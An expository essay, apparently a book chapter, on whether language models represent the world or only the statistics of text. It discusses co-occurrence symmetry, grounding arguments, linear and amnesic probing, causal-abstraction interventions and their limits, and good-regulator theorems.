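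It may seem surprising that counts of neighbouring words contain anything as orderly as a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this order mathematically. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together in a text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The strength of the association between them is

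Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Programs such as word2vec, which produce static embeddings, in effect look for vectors whose inner products reproduce these associations:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

The solution breaks the table M into patterns across the words, called eigenvectors, and gives each word one coordinate per pattern, with the strongest patterns first.

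The next step is an assumption about the text. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are, so that January goes with February just as July goes with August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. They checked it against real text and found that it holds well. In symbols,

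Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. The symmetry largely fixes what the patterns look like, whatever C is.

The four seasons show how. Let the association be 1 between a season and itself, 0.4 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones. The following vectors reproduce the whole table:

| Season | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
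| Summer | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Autumn | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 | 0.67 |

For spring and summer, the products of the four coordinates add up to 0.4, and for spring and autumn they add up to 0. The fourth coordinate is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The first two place the seasons around a circle in the right order, although the table contained only the strength of each association. The third is a smaller, faster oscillation.

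With twelve months the pattern is the same. If θ is a month's angle on the calendar, its vector, measured from the average, is

w = (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

and for associations like those in real text the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on get smaller. The strongest two coordinates therefore draw a circle, like the ones that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in language models.

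Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to join up at the ends. The slowest wave is low for early years and high for late ones, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, these two make an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Places vary in two directions, so their slowest waves run across the map and form a curved sheet. There is no neat formula for irregularly placed points, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns for the 48 contiguous American states from the distances between them. These resembled the patterns in both word vectors and a language model's activations.

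A linear probe can read coordinates from such vectors because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If the probe uses the r strongest coordinates, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. So a probe should be able to recover years and latitudes even if the system only recorded how often words occur together. Waves fitted to one part of a map also may not fit the rest, which may partly explain why every representation failed on missing continents. A system with a faithful but curved map could fail that test too.

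Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from their Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is ambiguous.) The deletion affects only 144 entries in a table for 25,000 words, and many other words carry the same information. "Ski", for example, occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If the season affects how often people use each word, and each word's use peaks at its own time of year, then the association between any two seasonal words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The symmetry then no longer has to be assumed.

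The proofs concern word embeddings, but language models also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Still, the derivation explains why similar shapes turn up in very different models. It also makes "just statistics" a misleading description of these shapes, because the statistics have causes. For example, people write about skiing in December because there is snow. But those causes needn't be facts about the real world. In 2012 Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Although Middle-earth is fictional, the match with its map is as real as the match for Peru.

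### The octopus and the colour words

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone could never give a system access to what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think that language models trained only on text are in the same position.

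Language models seem able to capture some of the world's structure from text alone, since structural correspondence doesn't require contact with the things words refer to. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave prompts containing colour words to three language models trained only on text, and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

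Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that such a match could give a model's states real-world content, but only if the model exploits it. The match may instead be a coincidence, as Newman's objection leads us to expect, or a by-product of a match with text. If the model's states match the way people use colour words, and the use of colour words matches the colours, then the states will match the colours too. If the model exploits only the match with word use, its states represent facts about text.

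To decide between these, Williams asks which match explains the model's success. (He also requires that the model's processing respond to the relation between its states.) But success depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

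Like Shea, Williams determines a system's task from the process that shaped it. Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text, and this training rewards likely continuations even when they are false. Many then go through a second stage, in which people compare their answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps change the model. Williams concludes that a model with only the first kind of training has the task of predicting text, while the second kind can give it the task of answering truthfully.

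Training a network to predict the next word doesn't settle whether its internal states represent the world or the text. A person guessing the next word of a newspaper report would do well to think about the events it describes. A network might similarly use the real relations between countries and capitals to find a probable word, even when predicting the words of someone who is bad at geography. Or it might use the relations between the names in the text. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the geometry of the activations to match either the world or the text more closely, and seeing which change improves prediction more. The test works only where the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

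The nearest experiment Williams describes is by Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 pushed activations towards or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made two language models much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that neither model had learned from human feedback, so the researchers should have scored probable answers rather than correct ones. They also changed only how well the activations matched real space. Without a comparable change to the match with text, the result can't show whether the structure belongs to the world or to the text.

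### What the training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, had already argued that at least some language models meet the conditions for referring to things in the world. Part of their case is that human feedback is used to align a model's outputs with the facts, which could give the model a function that involves the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds a point about the causal half of the problem. A model is linked to Cleopatra only through what people have written about her, but so is everyone alive today.

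Others doubt that feedback connects models to the world. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), the activations of a model that has only learned to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, and further training redirects them towards human beliefs. In the Polish example, if the raters haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw", so the training favours agreement with the raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly holds that language models borrow their connection to the world from human raters. On his view, theories based on selection are credible for animals that had to feed and flee, but not when the selection is for adequate language.

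Neander treated light as only the frog's means of responding to an object, and perhaps text plays the same part for a language model. But a frog that snaps at the right pattern of light goes hungry if there is no fly, whereas a model loses nothing in pretraining when it correctly predicts a word that expresses a false belief. Human feedback makes the model's situation somewhat more like the frog's, since raters can check facts and often do. A model rewarded only when its computer code ran correctly would be closer still, because the reward would depend on the outcome rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

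This challenge does not rule out competence about the world, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* itself argues that a system can understand, and so be competent, without states directed at the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant also answers in favor of text, but his question is what a whole language model represents. He treats it as philosophers of science treat a scientific model, and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed. That could be true even if some of the model's inner states represented cities.

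### Reference through similarity

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, defends the view that a language model's states can refer to things by having a similar structure. He replies to Newman that the match isn't trivial, because the relation, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is fixed before anyone looks for a match. This is a good reply to Newman, but it doesn't help against Williams's second alternative, because the match between a model and its text is no more trivial than the match with the world.

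Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers can align the vector spaces of two languages without a dictionary and then read off translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only how expressions relate to one another. But the derivation for months and places suggests that two bodies of text about the same world should have similar patterns of co-occurrence, so the relations among expressions might be enough to align them. Alignment with image models or brain recordings is more impressive, since those don't come from counts of words. Søgaard says such alignments support weak reference, which is reference to some other representation of the world, rather than strong reference, which is reference to the world itself.

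He answers the objection that a language model's function is only to predict words by arguing that models have too little memory to store their training text, so they have to guess, and that a model of the world makes good guesses possible. He also cites several studies in which models did better at their tasks when their structure was more similar to a knowledge base or to a model of another language. This is the right kind of evidence for Shea's account, which requires the match to explain success. But a model that matches a knowledge base more closely will probably also match the statistics of text more closely, so we would still need to vary the two matches separately.

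Søgaard also argues against the idea that only models trained on human feedback can refer. Suppose a model is already so good that the feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after feedback would then be identical, yet only the second would refer, and their copies would differ in the same way. He finds this absurd, but anyone who thinks that content depends on history has to accept such cases. They may be no more absurd than a perfect counterfeit banknote, which differs from a real one only in its history.

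Goldstein and Levinstein also conclude that language models represent the world, and they argue from several theories of content. For theories based on information, they cite probe results as evidence that activations carry information about the world. Barenholtz's results show that a file of averaged word vectors carries much of the same information, so this part of the case does less to set language models apart. Anyone who thinks that carrying this information is sufficient for representing the world has to say that the file represents it too.

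### Whether the distinction is idle

Whether a model's states match the world or the text matters because the two can differ. The capital of Poland, for example, can change while the text stays the same. In Othello the question hardly matters, because the moves determine the board. If text and world never differed in any case a model would meet, a representation of one would work exactly as well as a representation of the other, and no experiment on how well it worked could distinguish them. A strict theory of function might still give an answer, but the answer would make no difference to what the model did.

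In practice, the structure of the world and the structure of text differ often enough to matter. Barenholtz suggests testing models on items whose described location differs from the one their names and neighbours suggest. For example, a prompt could describe a new town called Little Helsinki on the coast of Chile, and a probe could find where the model places it. Averaged word vectors would pull the town towards Finland unless the words in the description outweighed the name. A model that put it at the right point on the Chilean coast, north of one named town and south of another, would be using relations between places that no text had recorded for Little Helsinki.

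Even then, the answer could vary between states of the same model. Søgaard thinks that structure naturally fixes the reference of colour words, while names depend more on a chain of speakers going back to the first person to use them. A model might locate Little Helsinki using something like a map and still answer "Warsaw" only because that is what people write.

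## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe might find Little Helsinki at the right point on the Chilean coast even if the model's output never depended on that location. Researchers tested for this kind of dependence in Othello and Sudoku models by editing activations, and the models' moves changed. But many probing studies report only the probe's score. According to Belinkov, people often take a good score to show that the representations are of good quality with respect to the property, or that the information in them is readable or extractable. All of this could be true even if the network doesn't use the information.

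### Decodable but idle

The corridor robot with a second unit for odd and even doors carries information it doesn't use. A linear probe can tell odd doors from even ones perfectly by reading that unit. But the robot works out its steps from the first unit alone, so holding the second at 0 doesn't change them.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues looked for information that language networks encode but don't need for their task. The networks had learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They encoded linguistic properties that didn't help with this task, and much of this information came from the word vectors they started with rather than from training. In some artificial tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that the researchers had scattered through the data as random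 noise.

Training does little to remove information that no later layer reads, because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and such information causes none. A transformer's residual stream also preserves this information by default.

Elazar and colleagues proposed a direct test in 2021, which they called amnesic probing: remove the property from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its job. They used BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech, they fitted a linear classifier for it with weights w, and subtracted from each activation vector h the part that lies along w:

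h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so that classifier gives the same output every time. Another classifier may still detect the property along a different direction, so researchers repeat the step until no linear classifier does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

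Such a test can mislead in two ways. First, subtracting directions also removes anything else that lies along them, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the property. Removing the same number of random directions gives some idea of the general damage. Second, the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read. Applied to the difference between black and white discs in the Othello network, it would leave nearly all the information about whose disc is whose, and a nonlinear probe could still work out the colours. The network would probably still play legally, but this wouldn't show whether it uses colour, because the edit wouldn't have removed that information.

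More recent evidence comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They fitted linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness to two small language models. They then approximated part of each layer's computation with sparse features, and traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the choice of the next token. Some features appeared in only one of the two traces. These are the results of removing different groups of features from the larger model, Gemma-2-2B:

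| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery for encoding a concept is separable from the machinery for producing output, though less so for truthfulness. The second and third rows are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The features in the second row were chosen because the tracing method had found that they contributed little to the next token, so the experiment mainly confirms that the tracing was accurate. In the last row, removing the shared features lowered the score most and also changed many tokens, which suggests that the network uses the toxicity information.

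The experiment also tested only the model's prediction of the next token. In one of its examples, a harassment report quotes something toxic and continues "The platform…", and the model may predict "removed". Even if the toxicity features don't affect that word, they could affect the next sentence.

### Harding's three criteria

Whether information is idle therefore depends on the task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds this into a set of criteria. Suppose a network is performing some task, and one of its layers produces an activation vector for each input. The pattern of these vectors represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if

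1. the pattern carries information about the property,
2. the network uses this information to perform the task, and
3. a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding takes these conditions from theories such as Shea's and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition. Harding aims to make each one testable.

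The test for information is whether a probe's error on new inputs is below some threshold. The test for use resembles amnesic probing but is more demanding. In one of Harding's examples, BERT should complete "The man with the children [blank] at us" with "waves" and not "wave". If BERT does this by using the number of each noun, an edit that removes the information about number should make the two verb forms about equally likely.

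To say what removing the information means, Harding looks at how certain a probe is about a given vector. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 and "plural" 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29 bits. At 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, and the probe is guessing. An edit a counts as removing the information from a vector h if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read the vector. The edit must also leave everything else in the vector unchanged, including, for example, the information about which noun goes with the verb. If the network then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

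Nobody knows how the later layers read the vector, so Harding quantifies over every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Two provisional limits are that the probe should be linear and no larger than necessary. Harding treats the full question of which probes are plausible as an open problem, and the answer matters a great deal, as the Othello colours example shows.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose BERT, after training to judge grammar, rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this with Harding's intervention, called *correct*, a researcher would change the activations so that the later layers treated "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether BERT then accepted the sentence. A later version of the paper adds that a state is incorrect if it leads the network to process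 the input as though the input had a property it lacks, and that this usually, but not always, makes the output worse. This partly answers Yetman's point that an inaccurate map can lead to success.

Yetman also objects that criteria tied to a task make claims about representation less general, and so less explanatory. If the same state helps BERT to choose verbs and to answer questions, we would like to say simply that it represents number, rather than make a separate claim for each task. This is a real drawback, but the tests need a task because they measure whether removing information makes the network worse at it. A researcher can still run the test on several tasks and make the general claim if the state passes on all of them.

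### Using a state and using a relation

Harding's tests concern information carried by states, but on a structural account, a relation between states represents a relation between things, so the network must use the relation. The two corridor robots each have one unit per door, but one counts how long activity takes to spread along its links, while the other looks up the number of steps. If, at door 0, someone switches unit 0 off and unit 2 on, both robots take one step instead of three. This intervention shows that both use the state, but it can't show that only the first uses the links. Likewise, flipping the disc on D3 shows that the Othello network uses its state for D3, but the moves would change in the same way whether or not the states for D3 and D4 were close together.

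Williams calls the further question one of causal sensitivity, meaning whether a relation between internal states affects later processing. He notes that a well-known study by Meng and colleagues traced the effects of changing particular activations in a language model, but did not examine relations between them. His best example of evidence for causal sensitivity is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They gave language models prompts such as "What is the capital of France? Paris. What is the capital of Poland?" and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activations. The model answers "Warsaw" when the vector is added and "Poland" when it is not.

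They then added the vector from the Polish case in other contexts. This tended to shift the model's output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the answer stayed the same, but the right city moved up the model's ranking of possible tokens. The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. It failed less often for some other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

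Since one vector works for many countries, the model can't be relying entirely on a separate entry for each. The step from a country's activations to its capital's seems to be roughly the same across countries, and the model takes that step when it answers. This is close to what Shea means by processing that treats a relation the same way regardless of which vehicles it connects. But the addition could also work partly as an instruction to name a capital, which later layers carry out by looking up each country's capital. Either view would explain the failures.

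Williams goes further and speculates, as he admits, that the model measures the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". Its answer would then depend directly on a relation between two states. He does not specify how a transformer would do this, but suggests that attention plays a part, since it takes in vectors from two tokens at once.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, makes a more general argument about attention. When a transformer decides how much token i should draw on token j, it computes

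score = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) / √d

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations at the two tokens, Q and K are learned matrices, and d is the number of entries in each product. The score depends on how the two vectors are related, and it determines what information moves between the tokens. Mallory concludes that attention makes the distances between vectors exploitable. Without such an operation, a set of vectors could mirror the structure of a domain, but no relation between them would represent anything. Mallory thinks this is the situation in recurrent networks, which compress everything into one vector and have no built-in step for comparing two.

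The distinction between having a structure and operating on it seems right, and it also excluded the imagined hues of place cells. But the argument doesn't show that a transformer uses every distance a researcher can measure. The matrices Q and K can stretch some directions and ignore others, so two vectors that are close in the full space may get a low attention score. Attention also compares vectors at different tokens, whereas in the Othello network the states for D3 and D4 are directions within the vector at a single token. If the network uses the relation between those two directions, it must do so by some means other than attention. It could, since the robot that counts rounds uses its structure without attention.

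### Interchange interventions

Removing information from a network can show that the network relies on it, but not how the network uses it. Causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019 and Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks, sets a higher standard. The researcher writes an algorithm for the task and tests whether changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables.

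Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows how this works. The input consists of four items, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. An obvious algorithm computes

v₁ = (does item 1 equal item 2?)

v₂ = (does item 3 equal item 4?)

answer = (does v₁ equal v₂?)

To find out whether a network has a state that works like v₁, the researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be a, a, b, c, so that v₁ is true, v₂ is false and the answer is "false". Let the source be d, e, f, f, so that v₁ is false, v₂ is true and the answer is again "false". The test then has four steps:

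1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give v₁ the value it has for the source. Both variables are now false, so the answer becomes "true".
2. Run the network on both inputs and record its activations at some layer.
3. Replace the part of the base's activations that is supposed to hold v₁ with the same part of the source's activations.
4. Let the network finish its run, and check whether it also answers "true".

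Swapping in activations from another input is called an interchange intervention. Neither input leads to "true" by itself, so the network can't pass by copying the source's answer. A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests it passes over many pairs of inputs. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every swap in the network has the same effect as the matching swap in the algorithm.

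The third step requires knowing which part of the activations holds v₁. It needn't be a group of neurons, since networks often spread a variable over many of them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations h as an equally long list of new variables. One block of the list, φ₁(h), is assigned to v₁, and φ₂(h) is the rest. The swap produces

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ₁(h_source), φ₂(h_base))

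Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and fits φ by gradient descent so that the network passes as many tests as possible. They allowed only rotations and reflections of the activation space, so that each variable would correspond to a set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

### Any algorithm in any network

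Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
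4. The network has enough neurons and layers to give each variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The paper shows that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The last assumption means that "any algorithm" covers only different ways of getting the same answers. The result is still damaging, because the method was supposed to distinguish between those ways.

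The proof builds φ in two stages. Since different inputs produce different activations, φ can rewrite the activations so that each new variable identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, while the real numbers are uncountable. The variable assigned to v₁ then determines the value of v₁, along with anything else that can be computed from the input.

A swap now produces a combination that no input would produce, with one variable from d, e, f, f and the others from a, a, b, c. The combination still identifies both inputs, because the spare variable always preserves the base, so it also determines the algorithm's answer after the swap, which here is "true". The inverse map φ⁻¹ must turn the combination back into activations, but nothing yet determines which, so the proof picks ones that no input produces and that make the network answer "true".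 There are always enough of these for every combination to get its own. The network then passes every test because the map was built to supply activations that produce the right answer, although the network may never have compared the first two items.

This is Newman's objection in a new setting. With enough pebbles, a relation between them could be chosen afterwards to match the island, and with enough neurons, the map in this proof can be chosen afterwards too. The result is more surprising than Newman's because requiring a structure to be used was supposed to answer his objection, and an interchange intervention looks like a test of use. The proof doesn't defeat Shea's version of the requirement, which says that the relation between vehicles must exist independently of how the system reacts to them. The map doesn't meet this condition, since it is chosen by selecting activations according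 to the answers they lead to.

### Aligning untrained networks

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to fit some. They trained small networks, with 16 neurons per layer, to more than 99 per cent accuracy on the matching task. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the algorithm above fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps it was close to perfect in every layer, so only the linear maps suggested that the network stopped keeping v₁ and v₂ apart in the third layer.

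They also fitted maps to networks with random weights, which can't do the task and so break the theorem's last assumption. The most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent. Another algorithm copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. It stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear maps were too small, so training may fail to find a map even when the theorem guarantees that one exists.

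The second task used language models from the Pythia family. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Swapping the variable should make the model name the other person. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved 100 per cent interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

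The two smaller models did worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations had become crowded into a few directions, making the information the map needed harder to extract. If so, the score with a powerful map mostly measures how much information about the input can still be recovered from the activations. A powerful probe measures that too, so the intervention adds little if the map can do the computation itself.

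A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of the largest model's training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. Training therefore put the variable into a form that a simple map could find.

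### Three replies

The most obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem then no longer applies and the results from the Pythia models look sensible. But a linear map would miss information that some networks store nonlinearly, as the small recurrent networks did with their sequences of tokens. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because we may overlook what is there if we use only linear maps, but can find anything if we leave the maps unrestricted. They admit that their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but say they can't formally justify this. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher interchange accuracy than the model's accuracy at the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

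A second reply is that a real alignment should carry over to new cases. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it stores a suitable response to every possible swap. The fitted maps worked on unseen test examples, but their accuracy was low when the test prompts for the Pythia task contained only names absent from the fitting. The maps had apparently learned what to do with particular names. This resembles the probes that failed on missing continents, and it suggests that ordinary held-out examples are too easy a test here as well. Failure on new names doesn't show that the model lacks the algorithm, though, because the map may have learned it badly.

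The third reply is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes and proposed solutions such as random control tasks and description length. Arora and colleagues have since used control tasks with causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled, and nobody has established how much accuracy should justify an extra layer in the map. For many purposes we may not need to know. If a map of a fixed size works on the trained model and fails on an untrained copy, the difference must come from training, whatever the right size is. But other algorithms may fit too. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

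### Edits the network never makes

In 2024 Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along a direction can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the direction is supposed to represent. They called this problem an interpretability illusion, and using linear maps doesn't avoid it.

A robot with three units shows how it can happen. At door p, the first and third units are at p and the second is at 0. The robot computes its steps as

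steps = 3 − (third unit) − 2 × (second unit)

The network ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so only the third affects how many steps the robot takes. But a linear probe along the direction that combines the first two units equally reads the door number perfectly. Suppose a researcher then tries an interchange intervention along this direction, with door 0 as the base and door 2 as the source. The activations are (0, 0, 0) for door 0 and (2, 0, 2) for door 2. Giving the base the source's value along this direction changes the base's activations to (1, 1, 0). The robot now takes 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 step, which is right for door 2.

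The same thing happens for every pair of doors. The probe and the intervention both succeed perfectly with a linear map, and the result holds for new doors, so none of the three replies would help. Yet the robot never uses this direction without intervention. The first unit supplied the information, the second supplied the effect, and only the edit connected them. Editing the units separately would have revealed this, because swapping either one alone leaves the robot taking three steps.

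Another warning sign is that the second unit is at 1, a value it never has in normal operation. The proof of Sutter and colleagues also relies on activations that no input produces. Checking whether edited activations resemble natural ones would therefore help. But unfamiliar activations don't always make an intervention worthless. The Othello network responded correctly even when researchers gave it boards that no legal game can reach, which was impressive because the boards were new.

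Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that they depend on how one defines causality. Jørgensen and colleagues also made the second point. In the example, changing the direction does cause the robot to take fewer steps, so the direction can correctly be called a cause. But this doesn't show that the robot normally uses the direction to find its way.

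Interventions can also miss a cause, as Aaron Mueller argued in 2024. Suppose another robot stores its door number in each of two units and uses the higher value. Setting just one unit to 0 changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the robot uses neither.

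## What behaviour shows about an inner model

If a robot stores its door number in two units, an experimenter who switches them off one at a time may fail to find it, yet the robot still reaches the charger from every door. That success may be enough evidence that the robot has an inner model. If no system could do a task well without one, researchers could infer the model from behaviour before finding it inside the system.

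### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved the statement in their title. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a control tower managing the traffic round an airport. They argued that if regulators must be models, then the brain must form models of its environment.

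Let S be the events in the system, R the regulator's actions and Z the outcomes. Each pair of an event and an action leads to one outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible, so that outcomes vary as little as they can. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator produces actions that are related to the events by a mapping

h: S → R

For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator responds to the same event with different actions at different times, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. This means it can always use the same response to that event without making the outcomes more varied, and so follow a mapping from events to actions.

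This shows that a good regulator does not need to act at random, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do just as well without being models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". The mapping also need not be informative, since it can assign the same action to every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. For example, a blind nailed shut keeps a room equally dark in all weather. Because the outcome never varies, the blind is an optimal regulator, and the theorem therefore counts it as a model of the weather.

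*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by Wentworth, adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state of the system, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. Giving the regulator only data from which it could work out the state fixes this problem. But the theorem then shows only that the regulator acts as if it had worked out the state, which it may never do internally.

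Conant and Ashby saw part of the difficulty. They noted that "isomorphism" had so many definitions that it might seem anyone could make their paper's title true by choosing a suitable one. They thought their own definition was natural enough to deserve a theorem, but the example of the nailed blind suggests that it was not.

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a corridor robot sees which door it is at, loses sight of the door, and only then is told where to go. It can step left, step right or stay. If the destination is always door 3, at the right-hand end of the corridor, the robot need only remember whether it is already there, because it must step right from every other door. If the destination could be any door, it must remember exactly where it is, because any two doors require different moves for some destination. More generally, suppose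 that a regulator must act optimally, keeps no more information than it needs, and may later face a wide enough range of tasks. Its memory must then match, one to one, the probabilities that the early information gives to each state of the system. This is a good reason to expect some systems to contain a world state, but it doesn't determine how they encode it. Any of the three codes for the four doors would work, including the two that lose the distances between them.

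Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what it takes to have one. They consider an agent that stays within some set of acceptable situations, where a situation consists of the agent's state and its environment's state. An observer can choose a group of these situations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the group pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

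The proof also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. They hold that models belong to the observer as much as to the system. Accepting this is reasonable in a theorem about every regulator, but such a theorem gives no reason to expect any particular structure inside a given network.

### Agents that can reach many goals

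Richens and colleagues ask what follows if an agent can achieve many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is, in each state, to lead to each next state. This is stricter than the definition used by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which covers only the current state of the world.

Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who can query an agent with different goals can recover an approximate model of its world from its choices alone. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as visiting the kitchen, then the living room, then the charging point, or a choice between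 such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

To see how, suppose the corridor is slippery, and a step to the right from door 1 reaches door 2 only seven times in ten. To recover this figure from the agent's behaviour:

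1. Set the agent a goal that involves going to door 1 and stepping right 100 times, returning to door 1 after each attempt.
2. Let it succeed in either of two ways: by reaching door 2 at most r times, or by reaching it more than r times.
3. See which of the two it pursues, and repeat with every r from 0 to 100.

The better bet is "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. A perfect agent switches between them at the median number of successes, 70, so the switching point reveals the probability to within about one hundredth. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

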